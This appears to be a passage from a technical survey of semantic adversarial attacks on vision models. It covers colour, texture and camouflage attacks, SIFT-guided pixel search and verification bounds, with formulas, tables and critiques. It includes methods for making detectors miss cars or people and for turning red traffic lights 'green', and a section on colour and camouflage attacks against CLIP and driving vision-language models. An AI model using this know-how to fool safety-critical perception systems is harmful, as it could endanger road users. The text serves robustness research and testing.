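A rule such as "walls can be any colour" depends on the designer's intuition. *Natural Color Fool* replaces such rules with a library of colours from real photographs. The library holds 20 colour distributions for each of 150 types of object, each taken from a different cluster of typical palettes. For cars, one distribution might come from a red car and another from a silver one.

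The attack segments the photograph, draws a random palette from the library for each type of object in it, and merges the palettes in proportion to the area that each object covers. It then changes the photograph's colours to match this target:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H, where T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H

Here x is a pixel's colour, μ is the photograph's average colour, and μ_H is the target's average. The matrices Σ and Σ_H describe how widely the colours in the photograph and the target are spread and how their channels vary together. T is a 3 × 3 matrix that stretches and rotates the first spread into the second. The attack uses regions to choose its target but applies the same T to every pixel, so it can only approximate the palette drawn for each object. In this it is closer to ReColorAdv than to ColorFool.

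The search draws 50 target palettes, keeps the one that best fools a substitute model, and then adjusts the entries of T by up to 0.2 in 15 gradient steps. It repeats this ten times and keeps the best result, for a total of 500 candidate palettes and 150 gradient steps per image.

*Natural Color Fool* also measures how much each part of its attack contributes. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, the full attack raised ResNet-50's error rate from 7.5% on unaltered images to 47.7%. The error rate was 33.0% without the gradient steps and the repeats, and 14.2% with an empty library. Realistic palettes therefore cause most of the added errors, even when the attacker only picks the best of 50.

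### How well the colour attacks transfer

*Natural Color Fool* compares six colour attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The table below shows the percentage of images that each network got wrong when the attacker used only ResNet-18. ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers, whose design differs greatly from ResNet's.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked directly) | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
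|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Global hue and saturation shift | 93.4 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 17.3 |
| ACE colour filter | 99.4 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 22.9 | 35.5 | 9.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 32.8 |

The direct results barely predict how well an attack transfers. The colour filter fooled ResNet-18 on 99.4% of images but raised ResNet-50's error rate by only 10.8 points, and ColorFool raised DeiT-S's by only 3.4 points. The global shift, the oldest and crudest attack in the table, transferred better than ColorFool and ACE to all three unseen networks.

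Natural Color Fool's lead may partly reflect how long each attack searches. ColorFool and the global shift stop at the first image that fools the substitute, which may be barely across the boundary between two labels. Natural Color Fool keeps searching for the image that fools the substitute most strongly. The competitors ran with their default settings, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with as much searching.

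JPEG compression had little effect on Natural Color Fool's attack on VGG-19 once clean error rates are subtracted, although the paper claims that some defences make the attack stronger. Images made with Inception-v3 fooled VGG-19 57.7% of the time without compression and 62.6% with it, but compression also raised VGG-19's error rate on unaltered images from 11.4% to 17.4%. The attack therefore added 46.3 percentage points without compression and 45.2 with it.

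### Whether removing the colour helps

Converting every picture to greyscale before classifying it gives little protection against ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on grey CIFAR-10 images, which reduced its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 88.3%. ReColorAdv then cut its accuracy to 4.1%. The conversion preserves changes in lightness, so an attacker who knows about it can concentrate on them.

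Converting images to greyscale helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it. In the *Natural Color Fool* tests, the conversion raised VGG-19's error rate on clean images from 11.4% to 26.7%, but the Natural Color Fool attack then added only 11.2 points to the error rate instead of 46.3. cAdv, which keeps lightness fixed, added 1.1 points instead of 12.0. A tester can also use greyscale as a diagnostic, because if an image still fools a classifier after conversion, the attack has changed more than the hue.

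### Colour attacks outside the computer

An attacker can recolour a wall in an image file without changing the face, but would have to repaint the wall to do the same in a real scene. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) makes this objection to cAdv, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool, and proposes coloured lighting instead. The objection matters for attacks on a camera in a car or at a door, but not when the attacker uploads a photograph to a content filter.

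A colour change is easier to produce physically when one rule applies to the whole image. In *Adversarial Color Film* (2022), the attacker puts a transparent coloured film in front of the camera. To compare colours, the researchers digitally added 27 films to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, making 1.35 million test images. Every film lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, and magenta lowered it most, by 36.6 percentage points to 49.3%. The test applied each film to every photograph, without searching for the one that worked best on each. An attacker who could pick the most harmful film for each photograph would do at least as well.

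### Tests on vision-language models

Most recent evidence concerns CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tests an early version, CLIP-RN50, on fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. When the model was shown a yellow aubergine, its predictions shifted towards other yellow things, such as lemons. Its accuracy was 81.0% on the standard test set and 51.3% on the unusual colours. Adding descriptions of visual attributes to the class texts raised accuracy on the unusual colours only to 55.1%.

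The paper attributes the whole 30-point drop to colour. This is plausible, but the colour variants form a separate test set, so the photographs may differ in other ways too. Recolouring the standard photographs would show whether colour alone explains the drop. It would also separate two possible causes: a yellow aubergine's unusual colour and its relative rarity in training data.

CLIP may also be unreliable at tying a colour to the right object. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested how well CLIP names the colour of an object or of its background. CLIP did fairly well on coloured objects, but for black, white and grey ones it tended to give the background's colour. If that carries over to classification, an attacker might be able to mislead CLIP by recolouring only the background.

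*ColorBench* (2025) tests how vision-language models handle colour. It recolours the region of a picture that matters for the question, the largest region, or the whole image. Each is shifted in hue by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with saturation and value fixed, which makes nine versions per picture. Human experts removed changes that looked unnatural or were too slight to see, leaving 493 original pictures. A tester can compare the versions to see whether an error depends on the object's colour or on its surroundings. However, three fixed shifts leave large gaps on the colour wheel, so a model that passes could still fail under a search like Hosseini and Poovendran's.

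*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tests an optimised colour attack on CLIP against its proposed defence, which cleans up images during classification. The defence assumes that adversarial changes are mainly fine detail, so it uses a blurred copy of the image as a trusted reference. With the defence, CLIP kept 57.3% accuracy against a small adversarial patch in a corner of the image, but only 3.7% against a colour filter with 64 pieces per channel, optimised for 50 steps. Blurring leaves broad areas of colour almost unchanged, so the reference image also contained the attack.

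## Changing texture

Texture is the pattern of a surface, such as the grain of wood or a zebra's stripes. It has no ready-made scale like the degrees by which an attacker can shift a hue, so most texture attacks measure it by recording which visual features an image classifier detects together in a picture.

### How a network measures texture

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Filters in the first layer respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers take the earlier maps as input and respond to larger, more complex patterns.

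Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by how often its features coincide, wherever in the image that happens. For each pair of feature maps in a layer, they multiply the two responses at every position and add up the products:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The grid of all the values G_ij is the layer's Gram matrix.

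Suppose a layer has one filter for stripes and one for orange, and an image has only four positions. For orange stripes, the stripe map might be 2, 0, 2, 0 and the orange map 1, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying the stripe map by itself at each position and adding the results gives 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8. Doing the same with the stripe map and the orange map gives 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4, and the orange map with itself gives 2.

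| Image | Stripe map | Orange map | Stripe × stripe | Stripe × orange | Orange × orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange stripes | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| The same stripes, moved | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Stripes next to orange patches | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Moving the stripes leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because the matrix does not record position. The last image has as much stripe and orange as the first, but the two never overlap, so the mixed product drops to 0.

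Gatys and colleagues compared two textures by adding up the squared differences between their Gram matrices and dividing by 4N²M², where N is the number of filters and M the number of positions. The mixed product appears twice in each matrix, so the first and last images differ by (4² + 4²)/(4 × 2² × 4²), or 0.125. To generate a texture, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image's Gram matrices in several layers of the network VGG-19 matched those of an example. The best results were almost indistinguishable from the original textures, although the method worked less well on regular patterns such as brick walls.

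An ordinary Gram matrix compares only features from the same layer. Yeh and Tang (2018), in *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations*, point out that this misses textures in which small features form large ones, such as white dots along a curve. They instead compare maps from two layers. They enlarge the coarser map to the size of the finer one, multiply the two position by position, and sum the results. If the fine map for dots is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the coarse map for curves is 3, 0, the coarse map becomes 3, 3, 0, 0 and the sum is 6. If the dots move off the curve, to 0, 0, 1, 1, the sum falls to 0, but neither layer's own Gram matrix changes.

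Yeh and Tang say that their cross-layer version gives better results than the same-layer version. It also imposes more constraints, which may be part of the reason it works better. They count fewer, 434,176 instead of 610,304, but a same-layer Gram matrix contains almost every value twice, since stripe × orange equals orange × stripe. Counting each value once leaves 305,888 for the same-layer version.

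### How tAdv works

Bhattad and colleagues' tAdv, the companion to their colour attack cAdv, is a white-box, targeted attack that uses cross-layer Gram matrices. To make a classifier label a lighthouse as a nautilus, for example, tAdv gives the lighthouse photograph some of the texture of a nautilus photograph.

The attacker first chooses the photograph that supplies the texture. Bhattad and colleagues tried a random photograph, which left clearly visible traces, and a random one from the target class, which left fainter ones. The target-class photograph closest to the original in the network's feature space gave the most natural results. Its Gram matrices are similar to the original's, so the original has to change less.

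The attack then adjusts the pixels of the original photograph to reduce a weighted sum:

minimise α · L_texture(x, s) + β · J(F(x), t) over x

Here x is the altered image and s is the texture source. As in cAdv, F is the classifier, t is the target label and J is the cross-entropy loss. L_texture compares the cross-layer Gram matrices of x and s in VGG-19, and divides the differences by the spread of the values in x's matrices. Bhattad and colleagues added this division to keep the image from looking like a painting.

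Ordinary style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, also has a content loss that penalises changes to the scene, but tAdv omits this loss. Little in its formula would keep the lighthouse recognisable during a long search, so the attacker has to stop early. The standard version runs one round of 14 optimisation steps. A stronger version runs up to three rounds and stops after any round that leaves the classifier more than 90% confident in the target label.

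### What the two weights do

Most of tAdv's results use α = 250 and β = 0.001. The two losses are on different scales, so the raw numbers can't be compared, but Bhattad and colleagues chose them so that the texture loss supplies most of the gradient. A larger α adds more texture and makes artefacts easier to see, especially if the texture comes from an unrelated photograph. Their test of different weights on ResNet-50 gave these targeted success rates:

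| Classification weight β | α = 250 | α = 500 | α = 750 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| 0.001 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

Bhattad and colleagues say that increasing the texture weight α raises the success rate. The table supports this at β = 0.001, but at β = 0.0001 the rate falls as α increases.

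The top row matters most for interpreting the attack, because with β = 0 only the texture loss remains. If its values are correct, matching textures alone produces the target label almost every time once α reaches 500. There are two reasons to doubt them. First, three of the four values are identical to those in the row below, even to the second decimal place in the original table, which may be a copying error. Second, when β is 0, changing α only multiplies the whole loss by a constant. This can affect the size of the optimiser's steps, but not which image has the lowest loss, so a jump from 25.0% to 99.6% would be surprising. This row is worth rerunning before tAdv is used as evidence about texture.

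### Success and transfer

Bhattad and colleagues tested tAdv on the same ten ImageNet classes as cAdv. With α = 250, it produced the chosen label for 98.0% of images on ResNet-50, 99.7% on DenseNet-121 and 99.5% on VGG-19. With α = 500, the rates were 99.3%, 99.8% and 99.8%. The transfer results below use α = 250. (They give 99.0% for ResNet-50 attacked directly, a point higher than the main results for the same setting.)

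| Images made for | Fooled ResNet-50 | Fooled DenseNet-121 | Fooled VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 24.5% | 34.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.2% | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| VGG-19 | 20.2% | 24.4% | 99.9% |

Transfer between different networks therefore ranged from 20% to 35%, about the same as for cAdv. The two highest rates were for VGG-19, which tAdv also uses to measure texture, so these weren't tests on an entirely unseen network. But cAdv also transferred best to VGG-19 without using it, so VGG-19 may simply be easier to fool.

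### Whether people would call it a change of texture

Bhattad and colleagues describe tAdv's changes as "of high-frequency and yet imperceptible", meaning they consist of fine detail that people tend not to notice. But people can't name a change they can't see, so an image with an imperceptible change isn't a semantic adversarial example in the sense used here. It is closer to an ordinary adversarial example without a norm limit.

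The size of the changes supports the same conclusion. With α = 250, tAdv's largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a standard norm-bounded attack and 0.45 for cAdv. By an averaged ℓ2 measure, tAdv scored 0.041, the norm-bounded attack 0.030 and cAdv 0.071.

The target's texture also seems to matter less than the method's description suggests. With random photographs as the texture source, tAdv still produced the target label for 99.7% of images on ResNet-50 and 96.2% on VGG-19. A random photograph is unlikely to contain the texture of a nautilus, so the classification loss, despite its small weight, must have been the main cause of the change in label. tAdv's high success rate is therefore weak evidence that classifiers identify objects by texture. The main support for that claim comes from separate experiments on texture bias.

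Gram matrices are an imperfect measure of texture because they contain information about more than surfaces. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the objects in ImageNet photographs using only the Gram matrix from VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. tAdv matches layers almost as deep, so it may copy features of the target object along with its surface.

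Gram matrices also miss much of what people mean by texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". Gram matrices were computed with twelve networks, and a program grouped similar ones into 47 clusters. Knowing an image's cluster gave at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify its class, which is roughly like narrowing 47 classes down to seven. A classifier trained on the human labels might extract more from the same matrices, and tAdv's cross-layer version may also do better.

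A tester could check how much the texture contributes by taking it from another photograph of the original's class. If the classifier labelled a lighthouse "nautilus" just as often when the texture came from another lighthouse, the nautilus texture couldn't be the cause.

### Stains, bark and logos

AdvCam, which Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, introduced, makes changes that people can see but may take for ordinary wear or decoration. The attacker picks a region of the image and a style photograph, such as one of stains, snow or faded paint. The attack then changes only that region to reduce a combined loss:

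L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ · L_adv

L_style compares the adversarial image's Gram matrices with those of the style photograph. L_content keeps the features in deeper layers close to the original's, and L_smooth penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. L_adv falls as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong label. Duan and colleagues start with λ at 1,000 and raise it in steps of 1,000, up to 10,000, until the attack succeeds.

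The AdvCam experiments used one VGG-19 to make the images and another, with the same design but separate training, to test them. This is easier than transfer to a network of a different design. In a targeted test on 150 photographs, AdvCam succeeded on 122, or 81%. A norm-bounded attack with a limit of 16/255 succeeded on 132, and a conspicuous adversarial patch on 101. In a separate test, enlarging the region from 40 × 40 to 120 × 120 pixels raised the success rate by up to 40 percentage points, while raising λ added up to 20.

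Duan and colleagues also asked 130 people whether the successful images looked natural and realistic. They said yes for 80.7% of AdvCam images, 77.3% of the norm-bounded ones and 19.0% of those with a patch. The study included no unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show how often people would call those natural.

A printed pattern also has to work from different angles and in different light. AdvCam therefore rotates, resizes and recolours the image during the search, places it on random backgrounds, and optimises for the least favourable version. For the physical tests, Duan and colleagues printed the patterns on A4 or A3 paper and took 20 photographs from various angles and distances. A classifier labelled a piece of tree bark as a street sign, a jersey with a cartoon logo as an Irish terrier, and a stained street sign as a barbershop. The norm-bounded attack failed on the jersey even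 with changes of up to 128/255. The paper reports selected successes but no overall success rate, so the results show that the attack can work on a real object but not how often it does.

Some of AdvCam's digital examples change only the background. In one, posters on the wall behind a minivan make the classifier label the minivan as a traffic light. A tester should count such failures separately from those caused by changes to an object's own surface.

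### Patterns on cars and clothes

Most work on adversarial surface patterns targets object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. The attacker usually wants the detector to miss a car or a person altogether. Many papers report average precision (AP), which combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A stronger attack lowers AP more.

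To design a pattern for a car, an attacker typically renders a 3D model of the car, places it in a street scene from a driving simulator such as CARLA, and runs the detector on the result. As *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes, the attack repeats this from many angles, sums the gradients and updates the pattern. In symbols, it looks for the texture T that minimises the average loss over viewing conditions c:

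minimise E_c[ L_adv(T, c) ] over T

The designs differ in how they attach the pattern and how they obtain gradients. CAMOU (2019) repeated a small tile across the car and trained a second network to imitate the simulator, which supplied no gradients. Later attacks used renderers that do supply them. FCA covered the whole car so that the pattern would still work from a distance or when part of the car was hidden, and RAUCA added changes in weather and light. *ACTIVE* (2023) aimed for a pattern that works on different vehicles and detectors, and describes the result as similar to graffiti but still abstract. The pattern doesn't look natural, but it preserves the label because people would still call the object a car.

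Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, object to minimising average loss, because a pattern with a low average can still fail badly from certain angles or in certain light. Their attack searches for these cases and trains on them. It also replaces the simulator's simplified car with a model reconstructed from photographs, whose lighting can change independently of its paint. Compared with the best earlier method, it reduced average AP by a further 6.56% in digital tests and 6.12% in physical ones.

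In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), random clothing textures barely lowered a person detector's AP, while optimised ones reduced it to below 5.32% when the detector had no defence. The detector was therefore vulnerable to particular patterns rather than to unfamiliar clothes in general. The attack also weakened when the texture was slightly out of position, which is hard to avoid on real people because their body shapes vary.

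### Physical tests and current models

Recent physical tests on vehicles mostly use scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale car in printed film and photographed it from different angles and distances. The attack succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three groups of detectors, which included convolutional networks and vision transformers. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones.

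*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but on few images. A projector cast the camouflage onto 3D-printed cars, and a phone next to the projector photographed them. This setup keeps the pattern aligned with the camera, which makes the test much easier than painting a car and viewing it from all sides.

Results also vary widely between detectors, so a single success rate is a poor guide to how an attack will do on an untested detector. *VFACamou* (2026), whose textures are meant to work in changing poses and surroundings, reports success rates from 40% on YOLOv3 to 96% on Mask R-CNN and FCOS in one set of tests on eight detectors. The rate on the newer YOLOv9 was 56%. The strongest earlier attack in that comparison scored between 5% and 62%.

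Surface patterns may also affect systems that describe a scene and plan a response to it. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimises a texture for a vehicle's whole surface and reports that one pattern disrupted a driving model's perception, prediction and planning. A planning error could matter more than a wrong label because it affects what the car does next.

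In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) retested CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA in different weather and with a moving camera. All three became less effective, which is the main reason for caution about published success rates. Phute and colleagues also argue that a common way of testing overestimates how strong the attacks are. The scene is rendered with a plain coloured placeholder and the pattern is pasted over it afterwards, so an error of a few pixels can change the pattern's appearance from frame to frame, and the pattern doesn't respond properly to the scene's light.

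Their own tests use YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and DETR. The detector missed the object even without an attack in 14 of 100 sampled combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimiser, so tests of attacks on detectors need a clean baseline as much as tests on classifiers do.

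## Choosing pixels with SIFT keypoints

SIFT-guided attacks use keypoints to choose a small number of pixels to alter. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) introduced the approach in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* as a black-box test for image classifiers.

### How SIFT finds keypoints

Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, presents SIFT as a method for matching different views of the same object. It involves no neural network and works in five steps:

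1. Convert the image to greyscale and make several copies, each blurrier than the last.
2. Subtract neighbouring copies from each other. The difference is large where the image has a light or dark spot about as wide as the blur.
3. Compare each pixel in a difference image with its eight neighbours and with the nine nearest pixels in each of the two adjacent difference images. A pixel that is higher or lower than all 26 marks a possible keypoint. Halving the image and repeating the process finds larger spots.
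4. Work out the keypoint's exact position, its size, its response strength, and the main direction in which the brightness around it changes.
5. Divide a 16 × 16 patch around the keypoint into 16 cells and record how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of eight directions. The resulting 128 numbers are the keypoint's descriptor.

If an object appears twice as large in a second photograph, the same spot stands out at twice the blur, so SIFT can still find it. The descriptor measures directions relative to the keypoint's main direction, so it stays roughly the same when the picture is rotated. The attack uses only each keypoint's position, size and response strength.

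Wicker and colleagues call SIFT a reasonable proxy for human perception. In an example photograph of a cat in *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective* (2022), most keypoints fall on the animal. But SIFT responds to contrast wherever it occurs. If the cat sat in front of a hedge, many keypoints might fall on the leaves. A smooth car door might have none. Converting the image to greyscale also discards hue, so a lamp that changed from red to green at the same brightness would keep its keypoints.

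### Turning keypoints into a map

The attack turns the keypoints into a map that gives each pixel a probability of being chosen. Each keypoint i contributes a two-dimensional bell curve (a Gaussian), and the map adds them up:

G(x, y) = Σ_i φ_i · g_i(x) · h_i(y), where φ_i = r_i / Σ_j r_j

Here g_i and h_i are bell curves centred on the keypoint's column and row, with the keypoint's size as their standard deviation. (The paper's text calls the size the variance, but its formula uses it as the standard deviation.) The weight φ_i is the keypoint's response strength r_i as a share of the total, so more of the search happens around stronger keypoints.

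The paper prints a product over keypoints where this formula has a sum, and Wicker and colleagues kept the product in the version they published in 2018. The product is almost certainly a mistake, because a mixture of Gaussians is by definition a sum, and the paper's procedure produces a sum by picking a keypoint by its weight and then a pixel from that keypoint's Gaussian. The paper also handles columns and rows separately, which causes a second problem if someone adds up the Gaussians for each axis before combining the axes.

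The difference matters to anyone who reimplements the attack. For example, an invented grey image of 7 × 7 pixels has two keypoints of size 1. Keypoint A, at column 2, row 2, has three times the response strength of keypoint B, at column 6, row 6. The table shows the probability of choosing each of four pixels under each reading.

| Pixel (column, row) | Sum of whole Gaussians | Separate sum for each axis | Product, as printed |
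|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), keypoint A | 13.5% | 10.1% | 0.01% |
| (6, 6), keypoint B | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| (4, 4), halfway between them | 0.3% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| (2, 6), no keypoint nearby | under 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.01% |

The product wrongly concentrates the search halfway between the keypoints, and the weights cancel out. Adding each axis separately creates false peaks where one keypoint's column crosses the other's row. Only the first column of probabilities matches the method the paper describes.

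### One round of the game

Wicker and colleagues set up the search as a game in which two players take turns. The first player picks a keypoint. The second picks pixels near it and decides whether to raise or lower their values. In the experiments, the second player changes one pixel per turn and sets its values to the minimum or maximum, 0 or 1.

Suppose a classifier labels the 7 × 7 image "4". A trial game might go like this:

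1. The first player draws keypoint A, which has a 75% chance.
2. The second player draws the pixel at column 3, row 2, which has an 11% chance once A is chosen, and draws "raise" at random. The pixel turns white.
3. The label is still "4", so the game continues. The first player draws A again, and the second player turns the pixel at column 2, row 3 black.
4. The label changes to "9", which ends the game. Two values have changed, so the reward is 1/2.

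A game that needed five changes would get a reward of 1/5. A game also ends if the total change exceeds a set distance without causing an error. The reward depends only on the distance, so the search can use just the classifier's labels, although the safety guarantee discussed below also needs its probabilities.

Monte Carlo tree search decides which moves to explore. It stores the positions it has reached as a tree and records the total reward and number of visits for each. After every trial game, it adds the reward to each stored position on the path. To choose between moves, it scores each one as follows:

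average reward + √(2 ln n / n_j)

n is the number of games played from the current position, and n_j is the number that began with move j. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose seven of the first ten games began with A and earned 0.30 on average, while the other three began with B and earned 0.20 on average. A scores 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.11 and B scores 0.20 + 1.24 = 1.44, so the next game begins with B. After enough exploration, the search commits to the move with the highest average reward, which is A at this point, and continues from there.

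In the experiments, the method's two players cooperate, trying to find an error with the fewest changes. The paper also defines versions in which the second player moves at random or tries to make the first player's task harder.

### How few changes the search needs

Wicker and colleagues tested the game on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with a time limit of one minute per image. They compared it with two white-box attacks, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, the second of which ranks pixels by their effect on the output. They took the results for both from an earlier paper, so the comparison doesn't control for differences in the network or images.

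In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) later ran all the methods on the same networks. They added DeepGame, their successor to the SIFT-guided tool. They used the first 1,000 test images of each collection, excluded misclassified ones and allowed ten minutes per image. The table shows the average number of changes.

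| Attack | MNIST, first comparison | CIFAR-10, first comparison | MNIST, rerun by Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT-guided game | 14.1 values | 9 values | 27.96 pixels | 9.19 pixels |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 values | 5.8 pixels | 7.07 pixels | 3.52 pixels |
| JSMA | 17 or 20 values, depending on the version | 25 or 20 values | 33.86 pixels | 19.61 pixels |
| DeepGame | – | – | 6.11 pixels | 2.86 pixels |

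The first CIFAR-10 comparison counts pixels for Carlini-Wagner but colour values for the game. Each pixel has three values, so Carlini-Wagner's 5.8 pixels could be anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 values, and the game's 9 values could be as few as three pixels. These figures therefore don't show which attack needed fewer changes.

In the rerun, the SIFT-guided game changed about four times as many pixels as Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure was also twice the original one. A difference in units can't explain this, because each grey pixel has only one value. Different networks or settings may be the cause. The game still has the advantage of not needing gradients.

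In this comparison, DeepGame grouped pixels by how strongly they affected the classifier's output and used a different search algorithm, so its better results don't come from SIFT. Neither comparison includes the SIFT-guided search without the keypoints, so it remains unclear how much they help. Wicker and colleagues say the tree search can learn where to search even from a random starting map, but more slowly. A tester could measure the keypoints' effect by running the same search for the same time with every pixel equally likely to be chosen at the start.

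Larger images need more changes. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, four published examples each took between 113 and 287 changes. In one, the label changed from great white shark to tiger shark, which would not count as a mistake in a test with broader labels. In another, it changed from crutch to bakery.

### Traffic lights

One test used a small network that had won a contest, run by the company Nexar, to classify dashboard-camera images. The network labels each image "red", "green" or "no traffic light", with about 90% accuracy. Each image has 112 × 112 pixels with three values each, or 37,632 values. Across 1,000 images, the search changed the label by altering 4.85 values on average, and took 0.3 seconds per image. In one example, altering a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

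Wicker and colleagues then ran a targeted attack on the 500 images that the network had not labelled "green". The attack made the network label all of them "green" and changed only 3.23 values per image on average, little more than one pixel's worth.

Oddly, the targeted attack needed fewer changes on average than the untargeted one, probably because the two averages cover different images. Every change to "green" is also a change of label, so if the untargeted search was equally thorough, it needed at most 3.23 changes on average for those 500 images. The other 500 must then have needed at least 6.47 on average to bring the overall figure to 4.85. This suggests that the network's label is easier to change from "red" or "no traffic light" than from "green", which is the more dangerous direction for a car.

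Some of the 500 changes may not have been errors. The selection excluded images that the network already labelled "green", but apparently kept green lights that it had mislabelled, and changing one of those labels to "green" corrects a mistake. The network's accuracy was about 90%, so there could be enough of these cases to matter, but they can't account for the whole result. Wicker and colleagues also call the threat somewhat artificial, because a real car would use other sensors too.

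### What the guarantee requires

A failed search for an adversarial example doesn't normally prove that none exists, since a longer search might find one. Wicker and colleagues state conditions under which a failed search would prove that there are none within a distance d of an image.

The proof covers a grid of images, in which each value differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ. To rule out errors between the grid points, the network must be Lipschitz, meaning that its confidence changes by at most a fixed amount ħ per unit of distance. If a change of label requires the confidence to change by at least ℓ, the label can't change within a distance of ℓ/ħ. The theorem therefore requires:

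τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ

For example, with ℓ = 0.1 and ħ = 5, the largest permitted step is 0.04. If an exhaustive search of a grid at least this fine finds no errors, there are none between the grid points either.

However, the theorem wrongly assumes that every image lies within half a step of a grid point. It measures distance as the sum of the changes to all values, and an image can be half a step away in each one, so a digit image, which has 784 values, can be 392 steps from the nearest grid point. Wu and colleagues' later theorem accounts for the number of values, which makes the required grid 784 times finer for a digit image, other things being equal. They also replace ℓ with the classifier's margin at each grid point. Without this change, ℓ would be close to zero, because two images just on either side of a boundary can have almost the same confidence.

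Even the original grid is far too large to search. For small images such as MNIST's, Wicker and colleagues estimate about 1,000^20 (10^60) game states, assuming games of about 20 moves. Checking a billion states per second would take 10^51 seconds, and finer steps would make the games longer. For ImageNet photographs, the estimate is 50,000^100 states.

The experiments therefore don't attempt the proof. They change pixel values straight to 0 or 1, skipping the values in between, and stop after a time limit or a set number of trials without improvement. If the search finds no error, the tester can report only how long it ran.

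### Game-based verification

Wu and colleagues changed the goal from proving an image safe to finding upper and lower bounds on its maximum safe radius, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound, and the tree search lowers this bound whenever it finds a closer one. A second search, Admissible A*, examines grid images in order of distance from the original and raises the lower bound as it rules out adversarial examples closer to it.

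The second search prioritises images near the original, but also estimates how far each one is from an error. It divides the gap between the top two probabilities by the sum of the maximum rates at which they can change. If the gap is 0.6 and each probability can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, the nearest error is at least 0.1 away. This estimate never exceeds the true distance, so the search can't skip a closer error on the grid.

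The two bounds meet in principle, to within an error that depends on the size of the steps, but in practice they stay far apart. For one handwritten "4", the closest adversarial example had an ℓ2 distance of 2.84, while the proven safe radius was only 0.012. Each iteration of the lower-bound search took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. The proof doesn't cover the number of values changed (ℓ0), the measure used in the attack comparisons above. It also requires a known limit on how fast the network's output can change.

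In a second version of the game, which is more useful for diagnosis, the first player tries to prevent an error by picking the region that is hardest to attack. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship divided into ten regions, the search found that an attacker allowed an ℓ2 distance above 1.75 could cause an error from any region. At a distance of 0.48, at least one region was safe. In three of the regions, changing a single value was enough to cause an error. Wu and colleagues' method can define regions using either SIFT or the network's own sensitivities, and this example used the sensitivities.

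### Do the errors survive camera movement?

In 2017, J. Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples pose little danger to self-driving cars because they stop working when the camera's distance or angle changes. Wicker and colleagues replied that their attack defeats this argument because SIFT is invariant to scale and rotation. They altered a photograph of a traffic light in Oxford so that the object detector YOLO misclassified it, then printed the altered image and photographed the print from several distances and angles. YOLO labelled the traffic light an oven, a television screen or a microwave.

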